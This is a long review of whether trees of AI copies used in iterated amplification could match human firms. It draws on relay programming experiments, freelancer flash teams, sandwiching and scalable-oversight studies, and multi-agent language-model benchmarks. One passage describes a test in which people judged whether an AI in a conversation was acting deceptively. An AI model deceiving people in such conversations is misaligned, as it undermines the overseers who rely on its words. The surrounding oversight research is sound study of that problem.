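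In *Within firm specialization*, Loken, Silliman and Willen (2026) designed a survey experiment in which 1,000 workers would read descriptions of jobs. Half would first read about colleagues whose tasks overlap a lot, and half about colleagues whose tasks overlap less. The workers would then say how much they expected people to learn. This design can measure what workers believe about overlapping tasks, but not how much they actually learn.

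### Engineers who need to know the same things

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who has worked on many engineering teams, explains in more detail why overlap helps. He agrees that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. But in his experience, all ten have to keep explaining things to one another until each understands much of what the others are doing.

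In his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, worked out what users needed, and calculated how much signal would survive on its way to the receiver. He wasn't the best person on the team at every one of these tasks, or even very good at every one. He did them because the solution to a problem often lay in a different part of the project. The best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once someone realized that users wanted something slightly different.

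If the team had split this project into a laser question and an algorithm question, each specialist could have answered correctly and the team could still have missed the best design. To use invented prices, the laser specialist might reply that the required laser costs $40,000, when a small change to the algorithm would have made a $2,000 laser good enough. To notice the cheaper option, someone has to know roughly what both parts of the project can do.

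Byrnes doubts a tree could work this way. He thinks the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it, because nobody would understand their own part well enough to do it.

In Wentworth's experience with technology startups, a product designer who can also write code and knows the product's codebase does far better than a designer and an engineer working together. He also reports that customers get better mortgages if they understand mortgages themselves than if they rely on a well-meaning salesperson. These are one person's impressions, but they agree with Byrnes's account.

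Both accounts are evidence against the idea that firms are strong because everyone has a separate specialty. But they do little to show that trees of identical copies can match firms, because Byrnes's engineers had different specialties as well as a lot of shared knowledge, and they needed plenty of time together to build that knowledge.

Copying could provide the shared knowledge in another way. If Hugh studied the whole design for a month and designers then made 100 copies of him, every copy would start out understanding all of it. No human team shares that much knowledge. But designers would have to copy Hugh again for each project, or train X on it, and the copies' knowledge would diverge as soon as they began to work. If one copy discovers that the laser overheats, the other 99 don't know it until someone tells them.

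### Shah's case for copies and Wentworth's replies

Shah thinks that comparisons with human organizations are too pessimistic about copies, and he and Wentworth argued about several of the differences.

Shah first argued that people in a typical bureaucracy don't seem to share its goals, whereas the copies in a tree would all be trying to do the task. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, and that their organizations still work badly. He also asked why imitations of people should behave any better than people do.

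Shah replied that he meant an AI system that has learned to do the task from human demonstrations or feedback, without picking up everything else that people want. He said producing such a system is probably the hard part. But he thought that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less office politics, because they are identical.

Wentworth's deeper worry is that bad results don't require bad motives, as with persuasive claims that travel up a tree. For example, a manager may keep returning to the analysts whose reports are easiest to follow until, after a few years and without anyone planning it, the firm has mostly confident analysts who leave out complications.

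Wentworth found Shah's argument about working methods more convincing. A firm has to teach its procedures to every employee, so training time grows with the number of people. In a tree, one model can learn a method once, and every copy can then use it. If a method takes 20 hours to learn, a firm of 10,000 people spends 200,000 hours learning it, while the designers of a tree could spend nearly all of that time improving the method.

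Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH's success depends on such methods, they should be more central to the proposals, and testing them with people should be a high priority. Copies also need to share more than a method. With a shared method, every copy could know how to report a problem with the laser and still not know whether this particular laser has one.

Shah's third argument was about scale. After 100 rounds of amplification in which every agent can ask two subquestions, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents. Shah expected the approximation to be fairly bad, but thought so many agents could use strategies no human bureaucracy has been able to try.

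Wentworth objected that human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He granted that something might change at enormous sizes, but said that people could defend almost any proposal by suggesting it will work once it is big enough. Shah agreed that scale is a reason for hope only if each increase in size helps at least slightly, from an individual to a small group, from a small group to a medium-sized one, and so on. He found it much harder to picture a giant number of copies of himself than a small coalition of them.

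Shah later added that large organizations are subject to outside rules that small teams can often ignore, and that a tree wouldn't have this problem. Wentworth suggested that safety requirements could have a similar effect, for instance if every copy had to keep its reasoning transparent. Shah thought this was possible, but mostly expected designers to pay closer attention to the effects of their feedback than outsiders do when they impose rules on a bureaucracy.

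They disagreed less about small groups. Shah imagined that a coalition of copies of himself would do much better than one copy, provided they had time to get used to a method and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of his own copies would do far better than he does alone. He expected a larger group to do fine too, mainly because it wouldn't use very many of its members.

That is enough to support the modest assumption that a few copies can outperform one, though it rests on two people's intuitions about themselves. Wentworth himself distrusts such intuitions because he thinks most people expect an organization of copies of themselves to work better than the ones they know, and that most of them are wrong, since ordinary organizations consist of people much like them.

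### Why splitting problems is hard

Wentworth thinks large organizations fail mainly because people are bad at finding new ways to divide up problems. Once someone has worked out how to split a kind of job into parts that fit together, others can copy the arrangement. But good divisions are rare, and anyone who could reliably find new ones would make a lot of money. Firms still struggle to do this despite the incentive, which is some evidence that it is hard.

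Copies of Hugh know no more than he does about how to split a problem. They can try many ways to split it, but then somebody has to recognize which one worked.

Wentworth thinks outsourcing fails here too. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who else could. In a firm, a metallurgist can at least catch another metallurgist's mistakes. A tree of generalists has to check some other way, such as testing a metal part until it breaks, and not every question can be tested like that.

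One defender of HCH replied that all this might make a tree inefficient but not incapable. A tree could devote more than 99 percent of its effort to making its answers reliable. Many teams could try different approaches and criticize one another, as scientists do. Each team could also be given the original question, so that one bad division of it at the top wouldn't ruin the whole effort.

Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because people still have to know which checks to run. If the tree misses something and its designers don't know what to look for, they can't tell. He added that even an undivided question can go wrong, since a person's written words may not quite express what they want. In software companies, a manager can explain a whole problem in reasonable detail and still get a program that solves the wrong one.

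The defender thought that a carefully chosen team, with good tools and plenty of data, would probably find most of the necessary checks. He was less confident about real amplification than about idealized HCH, because such elaborate precautions would be impractical in real training.

### Which way firms mislead

Specialization makes firms look like better evidence for trees than they are, and poor coordination does the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialization doubles what each person in a firm can do and coordination problems then waste half of it. The two effects cancel, and each person produces as much as a generalist working alone. If copies don't specialize but lose only a fifth of their work to coordination, each one produces 0.8 times as much as a lone generalist, so the firm makes the tree look better than it is.

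If specialization adds only 25 percent, each person in the firm produces about 0.63 times as much as a lone generalist after coordination losses, while each copy still produces 0.8 times as much. Using the firm to predict the tree's output would then underestimate the tree. With these losses, a person in the firm and a copy in the tree produce the same amount when specialization adds 60 percent.

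The field studies don't settle which case is more realistic. The threefold gain in the Ugandan model and the 30 percent gain in law offices both come largely from making better use of the most able people, which copying them would also do. The Swedish doctors' years of learning are a real loss for a tree, but nobody has converted them into a figure for this calculation. For the GitHub teams, more specialization went with lower output, so a tree may lose little there by not specializing. None of the studies measures how much easier coordination would be if the workers were copies.

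The calculation also assumes that a copy can do the work. Doors, routine contracts and much ordinary programming meet this condition if Hugh has the necessary skills, and for such work, evidence from firms may well understate how well a tree would perform. When a problem needs a metallurgist and no copy is one, firms are only weak evidence that a tree would succeed, even if the copies work together smoothly.

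Wentworth is more hopeful about copies that live in something like a society. He imagines many small teams working in person, with online forums for exchanging ideas, rewards for solving problems, and independent contractors. The copies would start out identical, but if they lived long enough, some could become metallurgists.

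## Experiments with people: short turns, expert teams and non-experts

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, while field studies observe firms where specialists, shared habits and office politics are mixed together. The research group Ought limited programmers to ten minutes each, a Stanford group gave freelance specialists a ready-made plan, and several groups have asked non-experts to get expert answers with the help of a language model.

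### Programming in ten-minute turns

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a test that Ought ran from September to November 2018. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it to another, who had seen none of the earlier work.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and a chain ended when someone computed the answer the website accepts. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the software enforced the time limit but didn't otherwise make players split up the work.

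The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. That is 12 hours of work per solution, or 8 to 36 times the estimate for one person. The comparison is rough because the 12 hours include work on unsolved problems. Many chains also stopped early. The 48 hours amount to 288 ten-minute turns, about seven per problem, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. Five turns take 50 minutes, less than some of the problems would take a person working alone.

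On one of the solved problems, Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and had the answer after three attempts. A problem called A Scoop of Blancmange got 13 attempts, and the final answer was off by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. It failed partly because the program kept a record of the digits in a number, and one line of code recorded the first digit wrongly. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, and ten minutes wasn't enough time to do that.

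One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. So decomposition worked when somebody had found a part that could be done separately, but bugs were hard to separate from the rest of the work. Players also invented labels to show which notes were worth reading, and in at least one document they proposed that some players only tidy up.

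Better notes may not always help. In an experiment mentioned in the discussion of the relay, people passed on advice about using a tool. Trying to pass on a theory of why it worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person then experimented less.

### The player who ignored the notes

Wentworth heard a less flattering account from a participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Then someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thinks this basically matches the official write-up. The participant's account fits the low success rate, but not Prize Strings, where players built on earlier work. Each account could be true of different problems.

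If a lone player solved some of the four, those solutions are not evidence for decomposition. Wentworth has pointed out that a group can in principle match any of its members by letting that member do the whole job.

A relay of strangers also has an advantage over a relay of copies, because differences between its members can help even if nobody specialized on purpose. Suppose one programmer in twenty can solve a certain problem in ten minutes. A chain of 41 randomly chosen programmers has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them, while a chain of 41 copies of one randomly chosen programmer has only a 5 percent chance, unless the copies can solve it together.

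Shah had made a forecast before anyone played. Buck Shlegeris, who invented the game and coauthored the 2018 paper with Christiano, had suggested a puzzle about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, which he thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as one person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. His intuition was that the relay would never finish unless one player happened to be an expert who could solve the puzzle in under ten minutes.

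He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. He wrote that the fifth player might plausibly ignore the first four, work out the answer and leave an explanation for others to turn into code. This is close to what Wentworth heard. The factor of fifty remains untested, because Ought's problems were much shorter than five hours and Shah gave no number for short problems.

Part of Shah's pessimism also applies to copies. He expected that even a copy of himself who knew the answer would find it hard to explain to a copy who didn't, although he thought explaining would be much harder between different people. He also thinks he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with harder problems.

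The relay shows very little about specialization, because everyone was a programmer and there was no comparison with a team of specialists or even with people working alone. It does show that short turns can cause serious trouble even when everyone has roughly the right profession. Copies might suffer less, since they would at least recognize each other's habits in the notes. In *Huddler*, Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) call familiarity with other members a fundamental condition for effective teams. They built a system to bring together online workers who already knew one another.

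The players also had little practice with the method, because most worked on only a few problems. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it had not been "particularly informative" about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. As Shah remembers it, Ought deliberately tested the hardest cases, and failure on those is weaker evidence that the method would fail on easier ones.

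Ought also built Mosaic, which is closer to HCH because each person sees one subquestion and not the rest of the tree. Some participants were "oracles", who had full background information and unlimited time. Ought had them answer the subquestions that would reveal least about decomposition, so that ordinary participants could spend their time on the others. In a later experiment, each participant judged one step of an argument about a movie review without seeing the review or the other steps. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones.

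### Specialists with a plan

Teams of freelancers have done much larger jobs online, but their members were specialists and had hours instead of minutes. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tested how much a good plan helps such a team. They hired 22 designers, user researchers and web developers from the freelance marketplace oDesk and randomly assigned them to six teams. Each team had to turn a sketch into a working mobile web app for planning a party.

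Three of the six teams were "flash teams". They received a plan that specified each task, who was responsible for it, what it required and what it should produce. Software notified people when it was their turn. The other three teams could use the same chat and shared folder but had to organize themselves. All six finished apps of acceptable quality.

| Team | Paid work | Time from start to finish | Cost |
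|---|---|---|---|
| Flash 1 | 11 h 2 min | 17 h 16 min | $212 |
| Flash 2 | 13 h 52 min | 24 h 10 min | $365 |
| Flash 3 | 14 h 13 min | 23 h 51 min | $216 |
| Self-managed 1 | 14 h 30 min | 37 h 3 min | $322 |
| Self-managed 2 | 29 h 20 min | 12 h 24 min | $613 |
| Self-managed 3 | 27 h 30 min | 37 h 1 min | $431 |

The flash teams averaged about 13 hours of work, compared with nearly 24 for the self-managed teams. Retelny and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, the lowest this test could give, because only one of the 20 ways to pick three teams out of six picks the three with the fewest hours. The test could reach that value only if every flash team worked fewer hours than every self-managed team, and one self-managed team came within 17 minutes of the slowest flash team.

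Freelancers in the self-managed teams often invented work while they waited for a colleague to finish. They also divided up the job badly, for example by running the final user test on a rough mockup and never evaluating the working app. They were experienced specialists, so being good at a job evidently doesn't make people good at dividing it up. The flash teams instead used a split that the researchers had based on a standard design process. This fits Wentworth's view that good ways of dividing work are hard to find but easy to reuse.

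Since both groups had the same kinds of specialists, the experiment measures the effect of structure. It doesn't show how a team of generalists would have done with the same plan.

### When the plan has to change

*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that flash teams kept failing in pilot tests on more open-ended projects, where nobody could write the plan in advance. The researchers therefore turned to a hierarchy of roles that anyone in the organization could propose to change.

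Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks to develop a product with a team of freelancers. One team built an app that lets ambulance crews send reports to a hospital, another made a storytelling card game, and the third made a website for planning client workshops. In total, 93 freelancers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. All three teams reached their goals, and outside experts rated the products acceptable. The typical task took about three hours, roughly 18 times as long as a turn in the relay, and the freelancers worked an average of 35 hours each.

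The freelancers and their leaders made 566 changes to the organizations' plans. Team leads made 68 percent of them, ordinary members 22 percent, and the people at the top only about 9 percent. Changing the plan from below is harder in weak HCH. A node can tell its parent that a question was badly chosen, and the parent can ask a new one, but the node can't warn a neighboring branch that is still working on the old plan. A tree can adapt more than a fixed workflow, but less freely than these organizations did.

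The card game shows how creative work can lose a consistent tone when people divide it up. Its leaders hired twelve poets to write short verses for the cards, then realized they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to turn the verses into a single set. Verses written by twelve copies of one poet might have needed less revision.

In the ambulance project, the leader needed someone who understood American medical privacy law but couldn't find anyone on the marketplace. He hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn the rules and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer. A generalist copy could also read the rules, but the engineer remembered what he learned for later tasks and had an expert to ask.

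Valentine and colleagues had no comparison group, and they claim to have shown that such organizations can work, not that they work better than others. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) conclude more generally that workflows constrain complex work. The failed pilots also suggest this, because those teams had specialists too, but expertise alone was not enough when the division of labor couldn't change.

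An experiment with workflows that online workers wrote themselves comes a little closer to comparing expertise with structure. According to the summary in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, expert workers who both split and solved the tasks reached solutions rapidly. Workflows also ran correctly when the requester edited them. This suggests that either expertise or outside correction can make up for a bad division of labor. The experiment doesn't show how much each adds, because it didn't vary them separately.

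### Non-experts with a knowledgeable helper

A team can ask a language model instead of hiring a specialist. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to study this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts only judge the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice.

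The first results came from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by letting people chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. One group answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but had only five minutes for each.

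People who used the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without it. The groups were very small, with five participants and 100 questions per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of the two tasks. Without help, those two had scored 84 and 89 percent, while the other four in each group averaged 57 and 49 percent. Excluding them made sense because the design needs people who lack a skill that the model has, but they were also the participants who most resembled specialists.

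In the exam task, the helper had the expertise that the participants lacked. It was a model that had learned from a huge amount of text, much of it by people who knew the subjects, and the participants contributed their own judgment and checked whether its answers were consistent. This is like a business owner consulting a lawyer, whereas amplification would need a crowd of business owners to manage without a lawyer. The story task is closer to a node's situation because the participants could read well and only lacked time. But they could question a helper that had access to far more of the story than they could read, while a node may have to rely on copies that each read one page.

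Wentworth regards sandwiching as a test of splitting problems, in which one side supplies the knowledge and the other knows what it wants. He expects poor results, because pairs of people, such as a designer and an engineer, already struggle with this. Another participant in the discussion objected that sandwiching can test any method of supervision, and that decomposition is only one such method. This objection seems right. A success would show that people can use a knowledgeable helper, but researchers would have to look at the method to see whether splitting the problem contributed.

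*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design to software. A user who can't fully specify or check a program guides a model in writing the program's requirements, and an expert who took no part judges them. The aim is to bring the non-expert's results close to those an expert supervisor would get.

### When the helper is better than the people

A review cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking by teams of people and AI systems, found that people have more trouble adding value when the AI does better alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 participants on 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and signs of deception.

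GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, and the human participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9 percent. A system that chose between the two according to their confidence reached 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so choosing perfectly would have raised the score to nearly 78 percent. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

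The researchers then tried to help people with 191 questions on which the model had little confidence. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so they seem to have had trouble noticing its mistakes.

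In another condition, Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80 percent, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't rise on questions about whether the AI in a conversation was acting deceptively. The researchers think this was because the subtasks covered the topics of the conversation rather than the deception. A conversation can be deceptive even if each remark in it is innocent on its own.

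Each of these gains was measured on at most about 30 questions. The gains also don't show that generalist people can replace an expert by splitting a question, because the model split the question, answered the parts for which its confidence was high and put together the result. The experiment suggests that whether splitting helps depends heavily on the task, as the example of the poets would predict.

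Another approach keeps the specialists but asks less of each. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that are beyond any single expert. It uses "complementary labels", which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For instance, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

Suppose each question has four answers, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model gives a ruled-out answer on 10 percent of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 30 percent, because the specialists catch only a third of its mistakes. A group can therefore estimate the model's accuracy on questions that none of its members can answer. But the members must know different things, because a thousand copies of one heart specialist could rule out only heart disease.

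### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares specialists with generalists while keeping the work and the organization the same. Such an experiment would need a job that requires several kinds of knowledge, such as planning how a small company will open an office abroad, which involves tax, employment law and property leases. The participants would start out knowing none of these subjects, so that the researchers could control what each person learns.

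Each team of three would have 120 hours in total for training and work. In the specialist teams, each person would spend 30 hours learning one subject and 10 hours on the plan. In the generalist teams, each person would spend 10 hours learning each of the three subjects and 10 hours on the plan. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which kind of team had written them.

To make sure that the specialists weren't just more able people, everyone would take part twice. The second job would need three new subjects, and the specialists and generalists would swap roles. Half the teams in each condition would get a ready-made plan for dividing up the job, as the flash teams did, and the rest would make their own. This would show how much expertise and structure each add, and whether specialists need a good plan more than generalists do.

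Two more conditions would make the comparison fairer to copies:

| Condition | Training | Work | Hours for people | Hours if one person could be copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 30 hours each, on one subject | 10 hours each | 120 | not applicable |
| Three generalists | 10 hours each per subject | 10 hours each | 120 | 60 |
| Three fully trained generalists | 30 hours each per subject | 10 hours each | 300 | 120 |
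| One fully trained person | 30 hours per subject | 30 hours | 120 | 120 |

The condition with three fully trained generalists would take human teams 300 hours. If one person could learn all three subjects and then be copied, it would take 120 hours, with 90 for training and 30 for work, the same total as for the specialists. If the generalists' plans were as good as the specialists', copying could replace specialization for that job. If they were better, the reason would probably be overlapping knowledge, as Byrnes's experience suggests. Comparing the teams with the person working alone would show whether dividing the work helped at all.

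Everyone in the experiment would still have ten hours or more, far longer than a node may have. Testing 15-minute turns would require 120 different people for the 30 hours of work, because anyone who took a second turn would remember the first. Training them all in all three subjects would take a total of 10,800 hours.

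## Experiments with language models: copies, assigned roles and written expertise

Hugh knows one or two trades, but a language model has learned from text by people in thousands of them. Every copy therefore starts with much of the knowledge that a firm divides among its staff. The same copy can explain a clause in a lease and describe how steel hardens. In the missing experiment with human teams, a language model would be closest to the person who learned all three subjects before being copied.

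This removes one reason to specialize, since nobody has to go through a second apprenticeship. But a model still lacks the knowledge that specialists never wrote down, and it may fail to use what it has read. Experimenters have varied how copies divide work, which roles they play, what written guidance they get, and whether a team's members are all copies of the same model.

### One copy or several, at equal cost

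Five copies use at least five times as much computing as one copy that answers once, so a team can outperform it without gaining anything from working together. A fair test lets the single copy think longer, or lets it answer five times and report its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much the choice of single-model baseline matters. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that could answer several times or had a matched budget.

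The audit includes experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which a single run answered 67.0 percent of questions correctly. A majority vote on the answers five copies gave before debating was correct 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent after they debated.

Debate can do harm because copies talk each other out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a fraction a of the wrong copies switch to the right answer, and a fraction b of the right copies switch to a wrong one. If a share p of the copies starts out right, that share changes by

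(1 − p)·a − p·b

Debate lowers accuracy whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75 percent. After one round, accuracy that started at 60 percent rises to 66 percent, while accuracy that started at 80 percent falls to 78 percent. Debate can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions even when it raises accuracy on hard ones.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect little from teams. A message from one copy to another can't contain more information about the answer than the text the first copy had. A single copy with all the text could write the same message and then reason from it just as the second copy would. So if a single copy makes perfect use of its text, no team can beat it.

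The test used questions that require several facts in a row and ran on Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all from 2025. Each system had the same limit on reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). With 500 tokens, the single copy averaged 39.0 percent, a planner that passed steps to a chain of workers averaged 37.6 percent, and a planner that gave workers parallel subtasks averaged 34.2 percent. The single copy was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except the smallest, 100 tokens. Some teams did better there, but the models hardly reasoned at all.

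Results differ on whether debate outperforms repeated answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate scored 1.3 points higher with comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on the same exam, debate scored 1.5 points lower. Gaps this small could easily depend on the choice of model.

### Tasks that split well and badly

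The largest of these experiments, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing. It used longer tasks, in which agents search, use tools and react to what they find. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The "centralized" team is closest to one level of an amplification tree, because one copy divides the task and the others report back to it.

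| Task | Success of one agent | Success of a centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |

Financial analysis splits well because one copy can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the effects on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent only has to look up the recipe, place six blocks and press a button. The team assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could see both at once.

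Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents in relative terms. Coordination used up much of their budget. A lone agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, while a centralized team took 27.7. The results for bugs and command-line work are rough because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This was the most robust pattern in the data. Later models can do more of these tasks alone, so if the pattern still holds, repeating the experiment with them would show less benefit from teams than the table does. Researchers would then need to look to harder tasks for gains.

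Comparisons at equal budgets show whether splitting is efficient, but supporters of amplification accept waste and mainly need the tree to keep improving after a single copy has stopped improving. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports some evidence of this from GPT-5 writing programs and proving them correct. An agent that worked in sequence did better to start a second independent attempt after about 22 calls to the model, while a system that split each proof into subgoals did better to keep expanding its first attempt until about 1,200 calls.

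### Inputs too long for one copy

Tran and Kiela assume that a copy uses all of its text equally well, but they point out that real models don't. When a long document contains only a few important details, a copy that reads one page may find a detail that a copy reading the whole document misses.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that exploits this. The top model never reads the whole input. It is given the input's length and opening, and writes programs that cut the input into pieces and send each piece to another model with a question. The answers go back into the program, so the top model doesn't have to read all of them either. In the main tests, GPT-5 did the splitting and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the pieces (both released in August 2025). The two models aren't strictly copies, and the system saves money the way Babbage's pin-maker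 did, by giving easier work to cheaper labor.

The questions in the hardest test could be answered only by comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. A list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs. The input was about 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit of 272,000.

| System | Score out of 100 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole list | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5 writes programs but can't call other models | 43.9 | $0.69 |
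| One level of calls | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Scores rose as the tree got deeper, as supporters of amplification would hope, but more than half of the improvement came before there was any tree, from letting one model handle the text with programs. Depth made little difference in the other tests. It also didn't help Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from 2025, which scored 23.1 with one level of calls and 21.1 with three. That model made more programming errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

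Zhang and colleagues also tried long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, using GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Alone, it solved 38.7 percent. As a recursive system it solved 50.6 percent, and 65.6 percent when the prompt included hints on how to split the problems. The averages hide a large difference between subjects:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints on splitting |
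|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model performed much worse when it split up the work, until someone told it how to split it. This supports Wentworth's view that good ways to divide work are hard to find.

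However, models can learn to split problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28 percent. This supports Shah's argument about working methods that all copies share.

Some later systems are even closer to HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, pass a subquestion to a fresh instance of itself, and continue with only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models learn to work this way, where each instance sees only its own part of the computation.

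### A million steps without a mistake

Errors can occur at many points in a large tree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether copies can keep errors under control. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

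A new call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, handled each move. Its prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the new position to the next call.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

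p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is practically zero with a single vote per move. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. In the actual run, the system got every move right.

Small steps matter because votes are easy to compare only when the answers are short. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a system with the same error rate that had each copy produce 10,000 moves at once would need about 22,000 times as much computing, because two copies would hardly ever produce the same correct list.

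Voting can't supply a skill that the copies lack. If each copy has only a 40 percent chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23 percent. Voting also requires the copies' mistakes to be unrelated. In two runs on 10,000 sample moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, but one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

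Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt, so no copy had to work it out. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The copies did the work of Prony's sixty to eighty calculators, and the researchers did the work of his mathematicians. The result shows that errors need not pile up as a tree grows, at least when somebody already knows how to divide the work into small, easy steps.

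### Telling a copy that it is an expert

Designers of agent teams often tell one copy that it is a lawyer and another that it is an engineer. If this made the copies experts, a tree could have specialists just by adding a sentence to each copy's prompt.

Early results were mixed. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared many assigned roles and found that a closely matched expert role could beat no role in three of four groups of subjects. But in law and computer science, the average expert role ranked below no role, even though the best one helped. Models did better on a general knowledge exam in a graduate-level role than in a college-level one, and worst in a high-school-level one. So a role can more easily keep a model from using knowledge it has than give it knowledge it lacks.

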